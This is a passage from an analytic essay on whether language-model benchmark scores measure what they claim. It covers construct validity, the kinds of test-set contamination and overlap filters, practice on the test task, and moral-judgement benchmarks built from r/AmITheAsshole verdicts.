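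A researcher choosing between models therefore needs to know how much the facts affect a model's answer, not just whether they do. The causal definition is still useful because it suggests an experiment in which the researcher changes the facts and sees whether the answer changes. Another correlation from the same kind of writing can't replace that experiment.

### The missing premise

When researchers treat agreement as evidence of judgement, they usually reason as follows:

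- The labels reflect the construct.
- The model's answers match the labels.
- Therefore the model's answers track the construct.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the answers may match a part of the labels that has nothing to do with the construct. Suppose the labels have a correlation of *a* with the construct, and the model's answers have a correlation of *b* with the labels. The correlation between the model's answers and the construct can then be anywhere between

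ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.6, which are both respectable correlations, the range is from −0.15 to 0.99. The judge could be nearly perfect or slightly worse than chance.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the unstated premise that nothing except the construct makes the answers and the labels match. If this is true, *b* is the product of *a* and the correlation we want, so that correlation is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Memorised labels or learned style would make the premise false.

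Very high correlations reduce the need for the premise. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the model's correlation with the construct must be at least 0.62. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point about a proposal to credit a new test with the track record of an older test that it predicts. They thought this was safe only if the two tests shared almost all their reliable variance. Forum votes are unlikely to have a correlation of 0.9 with good judgement, and checking would require some other standard of good judgement.

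Kane advised researchers to look for hidden assumptions because interpretations are often weakest there. When a model has trained on the labels' source, the missing premise is the obvious assumption to examine.

### Three claims from one score

A high agreement score might lead a researcher to make any of three claims:

1. The model predicts this community's labels.
2. The model predicts what people in general would say.
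3. The model judges well.

Learned style is relevant when the aim is to predict the community's verdicts. If forum members judge scornful narrators harshly, a model that has learned this will predict their verdicts better than one that hasn't. Messick makes the same point about difficult prose in a test of subject knowledge. If the only aim is to predict performance in a job that also requires reading, the difficult prose is relevant and the variation in scores it causes is valid. Memorised labels remain a problem because they help only with old posts. The forum's habits may also change, so a model that predicted verdicts well in one year may do worse a few years later.

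Learned style may make a model worse at predicting people in general, because a forum's members chose to join it and may have unusual views. The risk depends on the habit. A dislike of scornful narrators is probably common, so a model that picked it up on the forum may predict other people reasonably well. But if members also tend to side with whoever owns the house where a quarrel took place, and most people don't, the model will be wrong about most people whenever ownership affects its answer. A researcher can measure how well the model predicts the public by asking a random sample of people about the same posts.

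The threat is usually larger for the claim that the model judges well, because habits that everyone shares can also be mistakes. If almost everybody is too lenient towards narrators who sound sorry, a model that is equally lenient will predict the public accurately but misjudge those cases. A public survey wouldn't reveal the error, since the respondents would make it too. On a forum of experienced mediators, however, members' habits might be better than the public's, and a model that learned them would judge better but predict the public less accurately.

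Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, observed that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but also need more support. He added that support for an interpretation of test scores does not by itself justify a particular use of the scores. A company that showed a model could predict a forum's verdicts, or even judge quarrels well, would still have to show that the model should settle customers' disputes.

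### Two readers of the same forum

Two people could use different methods to predict the verdicts on 100 posts from the forum, half of which have the verdict "at fault". One has read the forum for years and might guess each verdict from the narrator's tone. The other is a newcomer who might ignore tone and work out who broke a promise, who paid, and who knew what. If each matches 80 of the 100 verdicts, the score doesn't show which method either person used.

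In one of the posts, a woman sells a bicycle that her brother had stored in her garage. She sold it without asking him, kept the money, and writes about him with scorn. The forum's verdict is "at fault", and both readers agree. A researcher then writes two new versions. One has the same facts in a sorrowful tone. The other keeps the scorn, but the brother had told her to sell the bicycle and keep the money.

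| Version of the post | Long-time reader | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Sold without asking, scornful tone | At fault | At fault |
| Sold without asking, sorrowful tone | Not at fault | At fault |
| Sold with permission, scornful tone | At fault | Not at fault |

The researcher needs to make both changes. If only the tone changed, someone who answered "at fault" to everything would look as sensible as the newcomer. Changing the facts shows that the newcomer's answers depend on what happened. To test models, researchers have rewritten real forum posts in a similar way.

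Which reader did better depends on what the researcher claims to measure. If it is the ability to judge well, and tone has no bearing on fault, the newcomer did better. If it is the ability to predict the forum, the researcher has to find out what members would say about the new versions. They might well forgive the sorrowful narrator, in which case the long-time reader was right to change their mind and the newcomer should have done so too. If it is the ability to predict people in general, the researcher would need a survey, and the results could favour either reader.

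In practice, changing only the tone of a post is difficult. A narrator who sounds sorry may seem more likely to have apologised, and an apology could reasonably affect the verdict. Tone can also be evidence about facts the post leaves out, since someone who writes about her brother with scorn may have treated him that way too. A careful judge who didn't know about the rewriting might therefore become a little less certain. This would not justify reversing the verdict in a case like the bicycle, where the post states the important facts.

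The original 100 posts may also contain some evidence. When tone and facts conflict, the long-time reader should tend to make mistakes where members followed the facts, and the newcomer where members followed the tone. But if only three or four posts contain such a conflict, there will be too few mistakes to tell the readers apart. This is the main reason to write new versions instead of collecting more posts of the usual kind.

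### Shared culture, useful cues and final verdicts

One objection is that people also learn their norms, including ideas about fairness, from a shared culture of parents, schools and neighbours. Nobody dismisses their judgement for that reason, so it seems unfair to dismiss a model's judgement because it learned from a forum.

It would be unfair to fault a model only for where it learned a norm. Cronbach and Meehl report a distinction drawn by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching improves pupils' intellectual work in school as well as their test scores, the rise in scores is consistent with a valid test, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, a researcher could train models with and without the forum data and compare how well they judge quarrels from other settings. If the data improved a model's judgments there too,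 the model would have learned something about quarrels, but if it improved only agreement with the forum's own verdicts, the model would have learned about the forum.

Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a shared culture, among people as well as models. Two brothers who agree that their family divides its bills fairly provide less confirmation than two strangers who agree. Similarly, a model trained on a forum provides less confirmation when it agrees with the forum than a model without that training would, even if the shared judgment is correct.

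Another objection is that competence includes using cues that work in practice. An experienced nurse may notice from a patient's colour that something is wrong, and no one would call this cheating. If scornful narrators are usually at fault, a model that uses scorn as a cue may simply be good at judging who is at fault.

Messick concedes that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of mathematical power as defined in American mathematics teachers' standards. Developers should likewise decide whether tone belongs to the construct before they see the scores, because otherwise they can call any cue that raised the score a skill.

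Even a legitimate cue is useful only while it remains connected to the construct. Illness changes a patient's colour, and patients seldom have a reason to disguise it. Narrators who knew that a model was going to judge them would have a reason to change their tone, and could easily do so by asking a chatbot to make them sound sorry. The model might then fail because people were using it, even though its agreement with the old labels had been real. A competent nurse can recognise when colour is misleading, for instance under coloured light, but a high agreement score on ordinary posts doesn't show that a model can recognise when tone is misleading.

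The last objection is that for some constructs, the community's judgment alone determines the right answer. Whether a joke is funny to a forum's members, for example, depends only on how they react to it. The same may be true of whether a comment fits the forum's customs.

This is correct for some constructs. Cronbach and Meehl say that construct validity needs investigation when nobody accepts a criterion as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. If researchers accept the community's verdict as the definition, judging well means predicting that verdict. The votes can still misrepresent the community's opinion, for instance because members who vote may differ from those who only read.

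One test of whether a construct is of this kind is whether members could make sense of saying "we got this one wrong". This would be an odd thing to say about a joke they had all laughed at, but a natural one about a quarrel if, for example, the brother proved that he had never agreed to the sale. Members who would then change their verdict were trying to judge something beyond their own opinion. A developer who names a benchmark after moral reasoning has also given up this defence, since the name implies that it measures more than one forum's approval.

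### How developers define and defend their constructs

Researchers can apply these distinctions only if a benchmark's developers explain what they meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often developers do this. They searched papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, used a language model for part of the screening, and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that remained.

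The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined their target. They considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark validly measured its target, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as realistic tasks. Realistic tasks help show that a benchmark covers its construct, but not that the construct alone produces the match.

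In the paper's results, 42.6% of benchmarks took data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, but its recommendations give 38.2% as the share that reused either benchmarks or exams. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing material makes test items more likely to appear in pretraining data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

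These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it did not report how many developers had checked whether their labels shared a source with the models' training data.

Bean and colleagues also looked more closely at GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though they thought contamination had probably helped raise scores over time. GSM8K's developers had also called it useful for studying models' informal reasoning, and Bean and colleagues wanted a clearer account of how success at school mathematics relates to reasoning more broadly.

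In their checklist, they recommend that developers study models' errors to see whether these are related to something other than the construct. They also recommend checking whether a benchmark's source materials, "or similar data", appear in common training collections. For a benchmark built from forum verdicts, developers would need to search those collections for the rest of the forum as well as the test posts.

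## Repeated items, paraphrased items and practised tasks

Many developers already search their training data for copies of test items (item contamination), but this finds only the most obvious exposure. The data may also contain semantic duplicates, which are test items in different words, or other questions of the kind the benchmark asks. Practice on those other questions is called training on the test task. Researchers can partly distinguish the three kinds of exposure because they raise scores on different items.

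Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and general knowledge, where the answers can be checked.

### Copies of the test

To measure the effect of item contamination, researchers put some of a benchmark's items into the training data and keep others out. If they choose the items at random, both groups should be equally hard, so a difference in accuracy must come from training on the items. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with questions from seven benchmarks. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those that appeared four times in its training data, and 95% of those that appeared 144 times.

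That model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio once recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Most recent models are trained on far more, and the extra text makes them forget earlier examples. When Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on 15 times the recommended amount, they could no longer detect any advantage on questions that had appeared 12 times in its training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about seven times the recommended amount of text. Four copies of a question added about one point to accuracy, and 144 copies added 19.

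Training on copies of test problems can raise a model's score without teaching it anything it can use on other problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores hardly changed with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same level as models that had seen no copies.

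A sharp fall in score after a harmless rewording is therefore a sign of item contamination. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve the problems in the first place. A larger model that already solves some of them might learn more from the copies. A stable score after rewording also doesn't rule out the other kinds of exposure.

### What word-overlap filters catch

Developers usually look for copies with an overlap filter. The filter takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test item (words 1 to 13, then 2 to 14, and so on) and flags or discards any training text that contains one of these runs. Shorter runs produce more false alarms because unrelated texts share common phrases, while longer runs miss more copies in which some words have been changed. A 13-word filter finds no match if every 13th word is different.

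*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters that developers described in nine model reports. All the methods named in the reports match text, and the word runs they look for range from 10 to 20 words. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for similar meaning, and it doesn't explain how the check works.

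Some developers also use overlap after training to sort test items into "clean" and "dirty" and compare a model's accuracy on the two. According to Bordt and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 estimated this way that overlap inflated scores by up to 8 points on one test of common sense and 14 on another. If some "clean" items have reworded copies in the training data, the comparison will underestimate the inflation.

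An item from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, shows how easily a reworded copy can get past a filter. It asks for a function "to flatten a given nested list structure", that is, to turn a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. Olmo 3's training data include a longer exercise that sets the same task, with a worked example and a different program as the solution. A model that has learned to do the exercise can do the test item. But the MBPP question is only ten words long, so a 13-word filter could find a match only in the code, and the two programs are written differently.

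### Searching for the same problem in other words

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item. They searched for such duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, covering 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

They first used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar content similar lists of numbers, to find 100 of the closest texts to each test item in each of five training datasets. A language model then judged whether each text was a duplicate of the test item, and a stronger model checked the texts judged to be duplicates.

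The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. They then ran published filters on these duplicates. The most effective filter, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. However, Olmo 3's developers had already filtered some of the texts searched, so overlap filters probably do better on raw data.

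A judge that looks at hundreds of candidates per item has many chances to make a mistake, and one wrongly accepted candidate is enough to count an item as having "at least one" duplicate. When the researchers compared the first judge with their own annotations, it had accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. This rate is too low to explain the MBPP result, since the judge accepted about 40% of the MBPP candidates. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, partly because of these misses and partly because they searched so little of the pretraining text.

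The figures also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only the algorithm. For example, the task in one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task in its match is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same method solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but noticing this is arguably part of the skill a programming test should measure.

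Other MBPP items are standard exercises, such as picking the even numbers out of a list, which almost anyone learning to program will meet. The 100% figure is good evidence that MBPP doesn't test a model on unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that the model has an unfair advantage over a human programmer, who has also practised such exercises.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical deduction, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers have since corrected this. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but they had no version trained without the copies for comparison.

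### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show how much they help. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) on duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves.

One benchmark was the murder-mystery part of MuSR. Each of its 250 stories comes from a logic tree that sets out the evidence about two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer. The researchers made semantic duplicates by having a language model write a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that didn't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, supplied worked reasoning for the fine-tuning examples.

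The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Seen" items had duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Where the data contained no duplicates, all items count as unseen.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
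| MuSR | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

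On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on new stories. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half but only 2 on the unseen half, as expected from memorisation. Rewritten MBPP solutions raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gains could be partly due to chance. Paraphrases made little difference on ZebraLogic, but those results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

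The rows for similar texts test a simpler explanation for the higher scores, that fine-tuning on any related material would have raised them. For these runs, the researchers used the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on ZebraLogic, so a similar subject was not enough to raise the scores.

For MuSR, however, the researchers found nothing like its problems in Olmo 3's data, so even the closest texts were not very close. This comparison can't show whether the model needed duplicates or just practice on murder mysteries of the same type. But accuracy rose just as much on the unseen half of the stories, and for those the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates, only other mysteries made in the same way. The gain on MuSR therefore seems to have come from practice on the task, and duplicates of particular items added nothing measurable.

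Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains that extend to a benchmark's unseen items but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is limited by weak control benchmarks. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model could get better at reasoning about mysteries and still score near chance on a test that hard. The control for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic puzzles to help with those.

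HumanEval, the control for MBPP, was the most suitable of the three controls, since it is also a set of Python exercises and Olmo 3 could already do more than half of them. Fine-tuning on rewritten MBPP solutions raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the gains spread to another benchmark. The researchers acknowledge the problems with the other two controls and recommend controls that cover the same subject and on which the model scores well above chance.

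They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate any given item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen stories. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen stories than versions trained on ordinary examples alone.

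This is the best evidence that duplicates could matter in practice, but the amount of duplication is less natural than it sounds. The rate came from MBPP, whose easy exercises have many duplicates, while MuSR had none in the data the researchers searched. Because every seen story had four duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. For Olmo 3, about half of the gap came from a decline in the comparison version, whose accuracy on the unseen stories fell from 57% after five passes to 51% after ten.

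### Practice on the kind of question

Developers can give a model practice on a benchmark's task without training it on the benchmark's items or duplicates of them. They might add question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of training text that gives trial models the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that some models get much more of this practice than others, which makes comparisons between them misleading. They don't consider the practice itself cheating.

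They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had been through pretraining but not the later training that makes a chatbot. The benchmarks were GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Developers' reports began to mention benchmark-like training data in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November 2023. To allow for differences in the computation used for pretraining, they fitted

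A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above r once log C passes the threshold c, and α is the slope of that rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate a newer model is, on average, than an older one that used the same computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

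The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' advantage was about half a point or less on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The gap shrank mostly because the older models improved, some of them from chance level to well above it.

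Even after this much fine-tuning, accuracy still rose steadily with pretraining computation, so the procedure closed the gap between older and newer models without removing every difference. The researchers also produced a similar gap on purpose. Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed it.

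These results alone don't rule out that newer models had seen the actual test items, but a further experiment makes that less likely to be the main explanation. MMLU prompts give the model four lettered options to choose from. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), without showing the options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice.

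Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks reduced both gaps to about one point. Scoring MMLU without lettered options reduced the gap there from 7 points to less than one. Memorized answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models were probably just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

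The correction assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has the same effect as practice during pretraining, and is extensive enough to make earlier practice irrelevant. These assumptions did not hold everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the newer models' advantage fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems only from 1.6 to 1.3. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

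### Later tests of the correction

The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models. Later studies have tested the method on more benchmarks and on somewhat newer models.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. The researchers still recommend scores without fine-tuning to anyone who plans to use a model as it is.

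Two of those three researchers had also worked on the original study. A separate team, Wang and Heckel (2026), agreed in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that unequal practice distorts comparisons, but criticised the method of correcting for it. One model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sets of reasoning examples they used to fine-tune it. A ranking could therefore depend on the evaluator's choice of examples.

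Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model practises on it, then answers each test question many times and receives a reward for answers that match its most common one. They applied this to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that developers had trained further to improve reasoning. In published results the improved versions led the original by 27 points on average, but after equal practice almost none of that lead remained. One version, which had learned from the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead, so extra training can produce gains that practice on the test task doesn't explain.

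The method uses the test questions themselves, so it might reintroduce item contamination. To check, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

Equal practice may also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever choices the developers make, at least one could gain by changing its own choice alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

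### When the label is an opinion

In all these studies, exposure can inflate a score, but it doesn't make the answer key wrong. For example, the solution to a mathematics problem is correct regardless of how many copies of it a model has read.

An inflated score also doesn't show that the ability is absent. The largest model in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues scored 68% on questions it had seen four times and 52% on questions it had never seen, while guessing would have given about 37%. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as confounded but warn against concluding that they are illusory. Unfamiliarity with a test's format can also make a score too low. On a test of medical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first and much better after practice with the format.

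Some of this applies directly to opinion labels, such as a forum's verdicts on quarrels. An overlap filter will miss a quarrel retold in different words. Practice on the task can also raise agreement, since a model will match more of the labels if it has learned which verdicts the forum uses and how common each is.

Semantic duplicates are harder to define for quarrels than for mathematics problems. Two wordings of the same equation have the same solution, but two accounts of the same quarrel may get different verdicts because one omits a broken promise or because they appeared on sites with different customs. Fresh variants are also harder to write. A researcher can calculate the new answer after changing the numbers in a mathematics problem, but has to ask people for a new verdict after changing the facts of a quarrel.

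Better performance on unseen items also means something different for verdicts than for mathematics problems. If a model solves more unseen mathematics problems after practice, it has learned something that produces correct answers, even if it works only on problems of that type. But a model that matches more unseen verdicts may have learned either to judge quarrels or to predict the forum's preferences.

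Equal fine-tuning can't separate these two possibilities. In the earlier example, Model A had mostly learned a forum's liking for jokes, and Model B was better at judging which comments were helpful. If a researcher fine-tuned both on thousands of the forum's votes, both would probably learn to favour jokes, because the votes reward them. The comparison would then be a fairer test of how well each model can learn to predict the forum's votes, but Model B might have become a worse judge of helpfulness.

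## Moral verdicts taken from a web forum

Several studies of how language models judge everyday conflicts take their labels from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Language models have been trained on many of these posts and replies. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes their training on Reddit, including this forum, as extensive.

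### From a thread to a label

A post has a short title, usually starting with "AITA" ("am I the asshole?"), and the author's account of the conflict. Other users reply with a code and, in most cases, their reasons:

- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the author is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the author is not at fault and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): both sides are at fault.
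- NAH ("no assholes here"): nobody is at fault.
- INFO: the post leaves out something the reader needs to know.

Only direct replies to a post count towards the forum's verdict, as Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. In the roughly 103,000 posts they used, dating from 2013 to April 2020, 59% of the verdicts cleared the poster (NTA or NAH) and 36% blamed the poster (YTA or ESH).

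Researchers turn these replies into a label in several ways. Some take the code in the comment with the most votes, some take the majority code, and some keep the whole distribution. They also have to decide what to do with ESH and NAH, which don't fit a choice between guilty and innocent. Suppose a post has 100 replies: 40 NTA, 30 YTA, 25 ESH and 5 NAH. The comment with the most votes is a YTA.

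| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Code of the top comment | At fault |
| Most common code | Not at fault |
| Majority, counting ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA | At fault (55 of 100) |
| Distribution, after dropping ESH and NAH | 57% "not at fault" (40 of 70) |

A model that clears this author is right under one rule and wrong under two others.

The rules also suit different constructs. A top comment could represent the reply voters most wanted to see, which depends on its wit and timing as well as its verdict. The majority could represent a typical commenter's opinion, and the distribution could represent how divided the commenters are. None of these is the same as who was at fault. A 60–40 split might mean that the two sides had equally good cases, or that the poster left out a fact and readers guessed differently about it.

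Commenters can read earlier replies before writing their own, so even a large majority may partly consist of people following one another. Chen and colleagues measured this influence in an experiment in which 2,159 people judged a dilemma from the forum twice. Between the two judgments, some participants saw what share of the forum agreed with them, and 8.9% of their verdicts changed, compared with 3.2% among those who did an unrelated task. The effect could be larger on the forum itself, where threads also contain arguments and vote counts. The researchers counted comments instead of votes for their own labels, partly because votes tend to accumulate on the majority side.

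Lourie and colleagues released Scruples, an early dataset of this type, in 2021. According to Chen and colleagues, it contains 625,000 judgements of 32,000 dilemmas from the forum, and many of the dilemmas had no clear consensus. Its age is now a problem for testing models, because the posts and verdicts have been public for years in both the original threads and the dataset, and a current model could have been trained on either. Researchers have since tried to address this by using posts newer than the model's training cutoff or by rewriting the posts.

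### New posts in other words

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts, with 684,360 direct replies, from July to December 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. They kept only replies with YTA or NTA, which made up at least 90% of the total, and relabelled YTA as "unacceptable" and NTA as "acceptable".

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to retell each post without the forum's vocabulary and structure. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling appeared to come from r/AmITheAsshole, and discarded it if any answer was yes. This left 7.2% of the posts, or 1,618 dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each.

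The researchers asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares that called the poster's behaviour acceptable. If 70% of commenters did and 95% of the model's answers did, the gap was 0.25. With 32 verdicts on each side, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.08 even if the model's true split matched the forum's on every dilemma.

The best single models had an average gap of about 0.25 (the paper's appendix gives 0.23 for OpenAI's o1, 0.24 for o3-mini and 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini). A panel that pooled answers from all the models did slightly better, at 0.22. The gaps were small where commenters nearly all agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas they rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

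An average gap of 0.25 is hard to interpret by itself, because two very different programs would also get it. One always gives the forum's majority verdict, and the other ignores the story and answers "acceptable" exactly half the time. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas in each range of agreement, from an even split to a unanimous verdict. The first program's gap is about 0.45 on the most divided fifth of the dilemmas and falls to 0.05 on the least divided fifth, so it averages 0.25. The second program's gap rises from 0.05 to 0.45 over the same range, which gives the same average.

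The breakdown by agreement shows that the models were more like the first program, since they tended to pick a side, and on clear cases it was usually the forum's. The gap therefore grows on divided dilemmas partly because the measure penalises any model that answers consistently when people disagree. That penalty is fair if the aim is to reproduce the forum's range of opinion, but less fair if the aim is to give a sound verdict, since a good judge may reach the same conclusion every time about a case that divides other people.

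Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap to 0.08 by giving the model a different set of moral values for each answer, such as honesty or child welfare. They drew the values at random, weighted by how often commenters mentioned them when discussing similar topics. Values drawn in the same way from a standard psychological list of six moral foundations didn't help, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the values that helped came from reasons commenters gave in the same dataset that supplied the labels, so the smaller gap is good evidence that the model can imitate this forum when given information about it, but weak evidence that its moral judgement improved.

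### What the recognition filter removes

GPT-4o-mini could connect a retelling with the forum without having seen the original post, because it could recognise the genre from details such as a wedding, a mother-in-law and an ultimatum. The model recognised more than nine posts in ten, but this is not evidence that it had memorised them, and the dates of the posts make memorisation unlikely.

The model may still apply the forum's norms to a post that passes the filter. If it has learned from the forum that homeowners may set any rule they like for their guests, it could apply this to a retelling that it doesn't associate with Reddit. The filter removes obvious signs of the source, and the post dates prevent recall of the verdict, but neither removes a learned style of judgment.

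The filter also makes the remaining dilemmas unusual. The researchers print one about a woman who develops vertigo after an accident and an injury at home. Her husband refuses to help with the housework, criticises the mess and withholds money. The retelling describes almost nothing she did that a reader could call unacceptable, yet the model has to decide whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable. Results on dilemmas like this may not apply to the other 93% of posts.

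The labels come from commenters who judged the original posts, but the models judged retellings. If a retelling left out an insult or an apology that had swayed the commenters, a model could read it correctly and still disagree with them. Some of the gap may come from such omissions. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed new human verdicts on the retellings or the models' verdicts on the original posts.

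GPT-4o-mini was also the rewriter, the judge of what was recognisable and one of the models tested. Other models might recognise some of the posts it missed. It might also have marked almost any story about a family quarrel as recognisable, and the study included no stories from outside the forum to check this.

Using recent posts is the simpler remedy, but it doesn't last. Posts from late 2024 were new to the models in this study, while the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include those posts and their verdicts. Anyone who reuses the dataset has to check the dates again, and replacing the old posts requires collecting new labels.

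### The same quarrel told differently

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how much the way a story is told affects the verdict. It uses 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 variants of each post, and four other models judged the originals and the variants.

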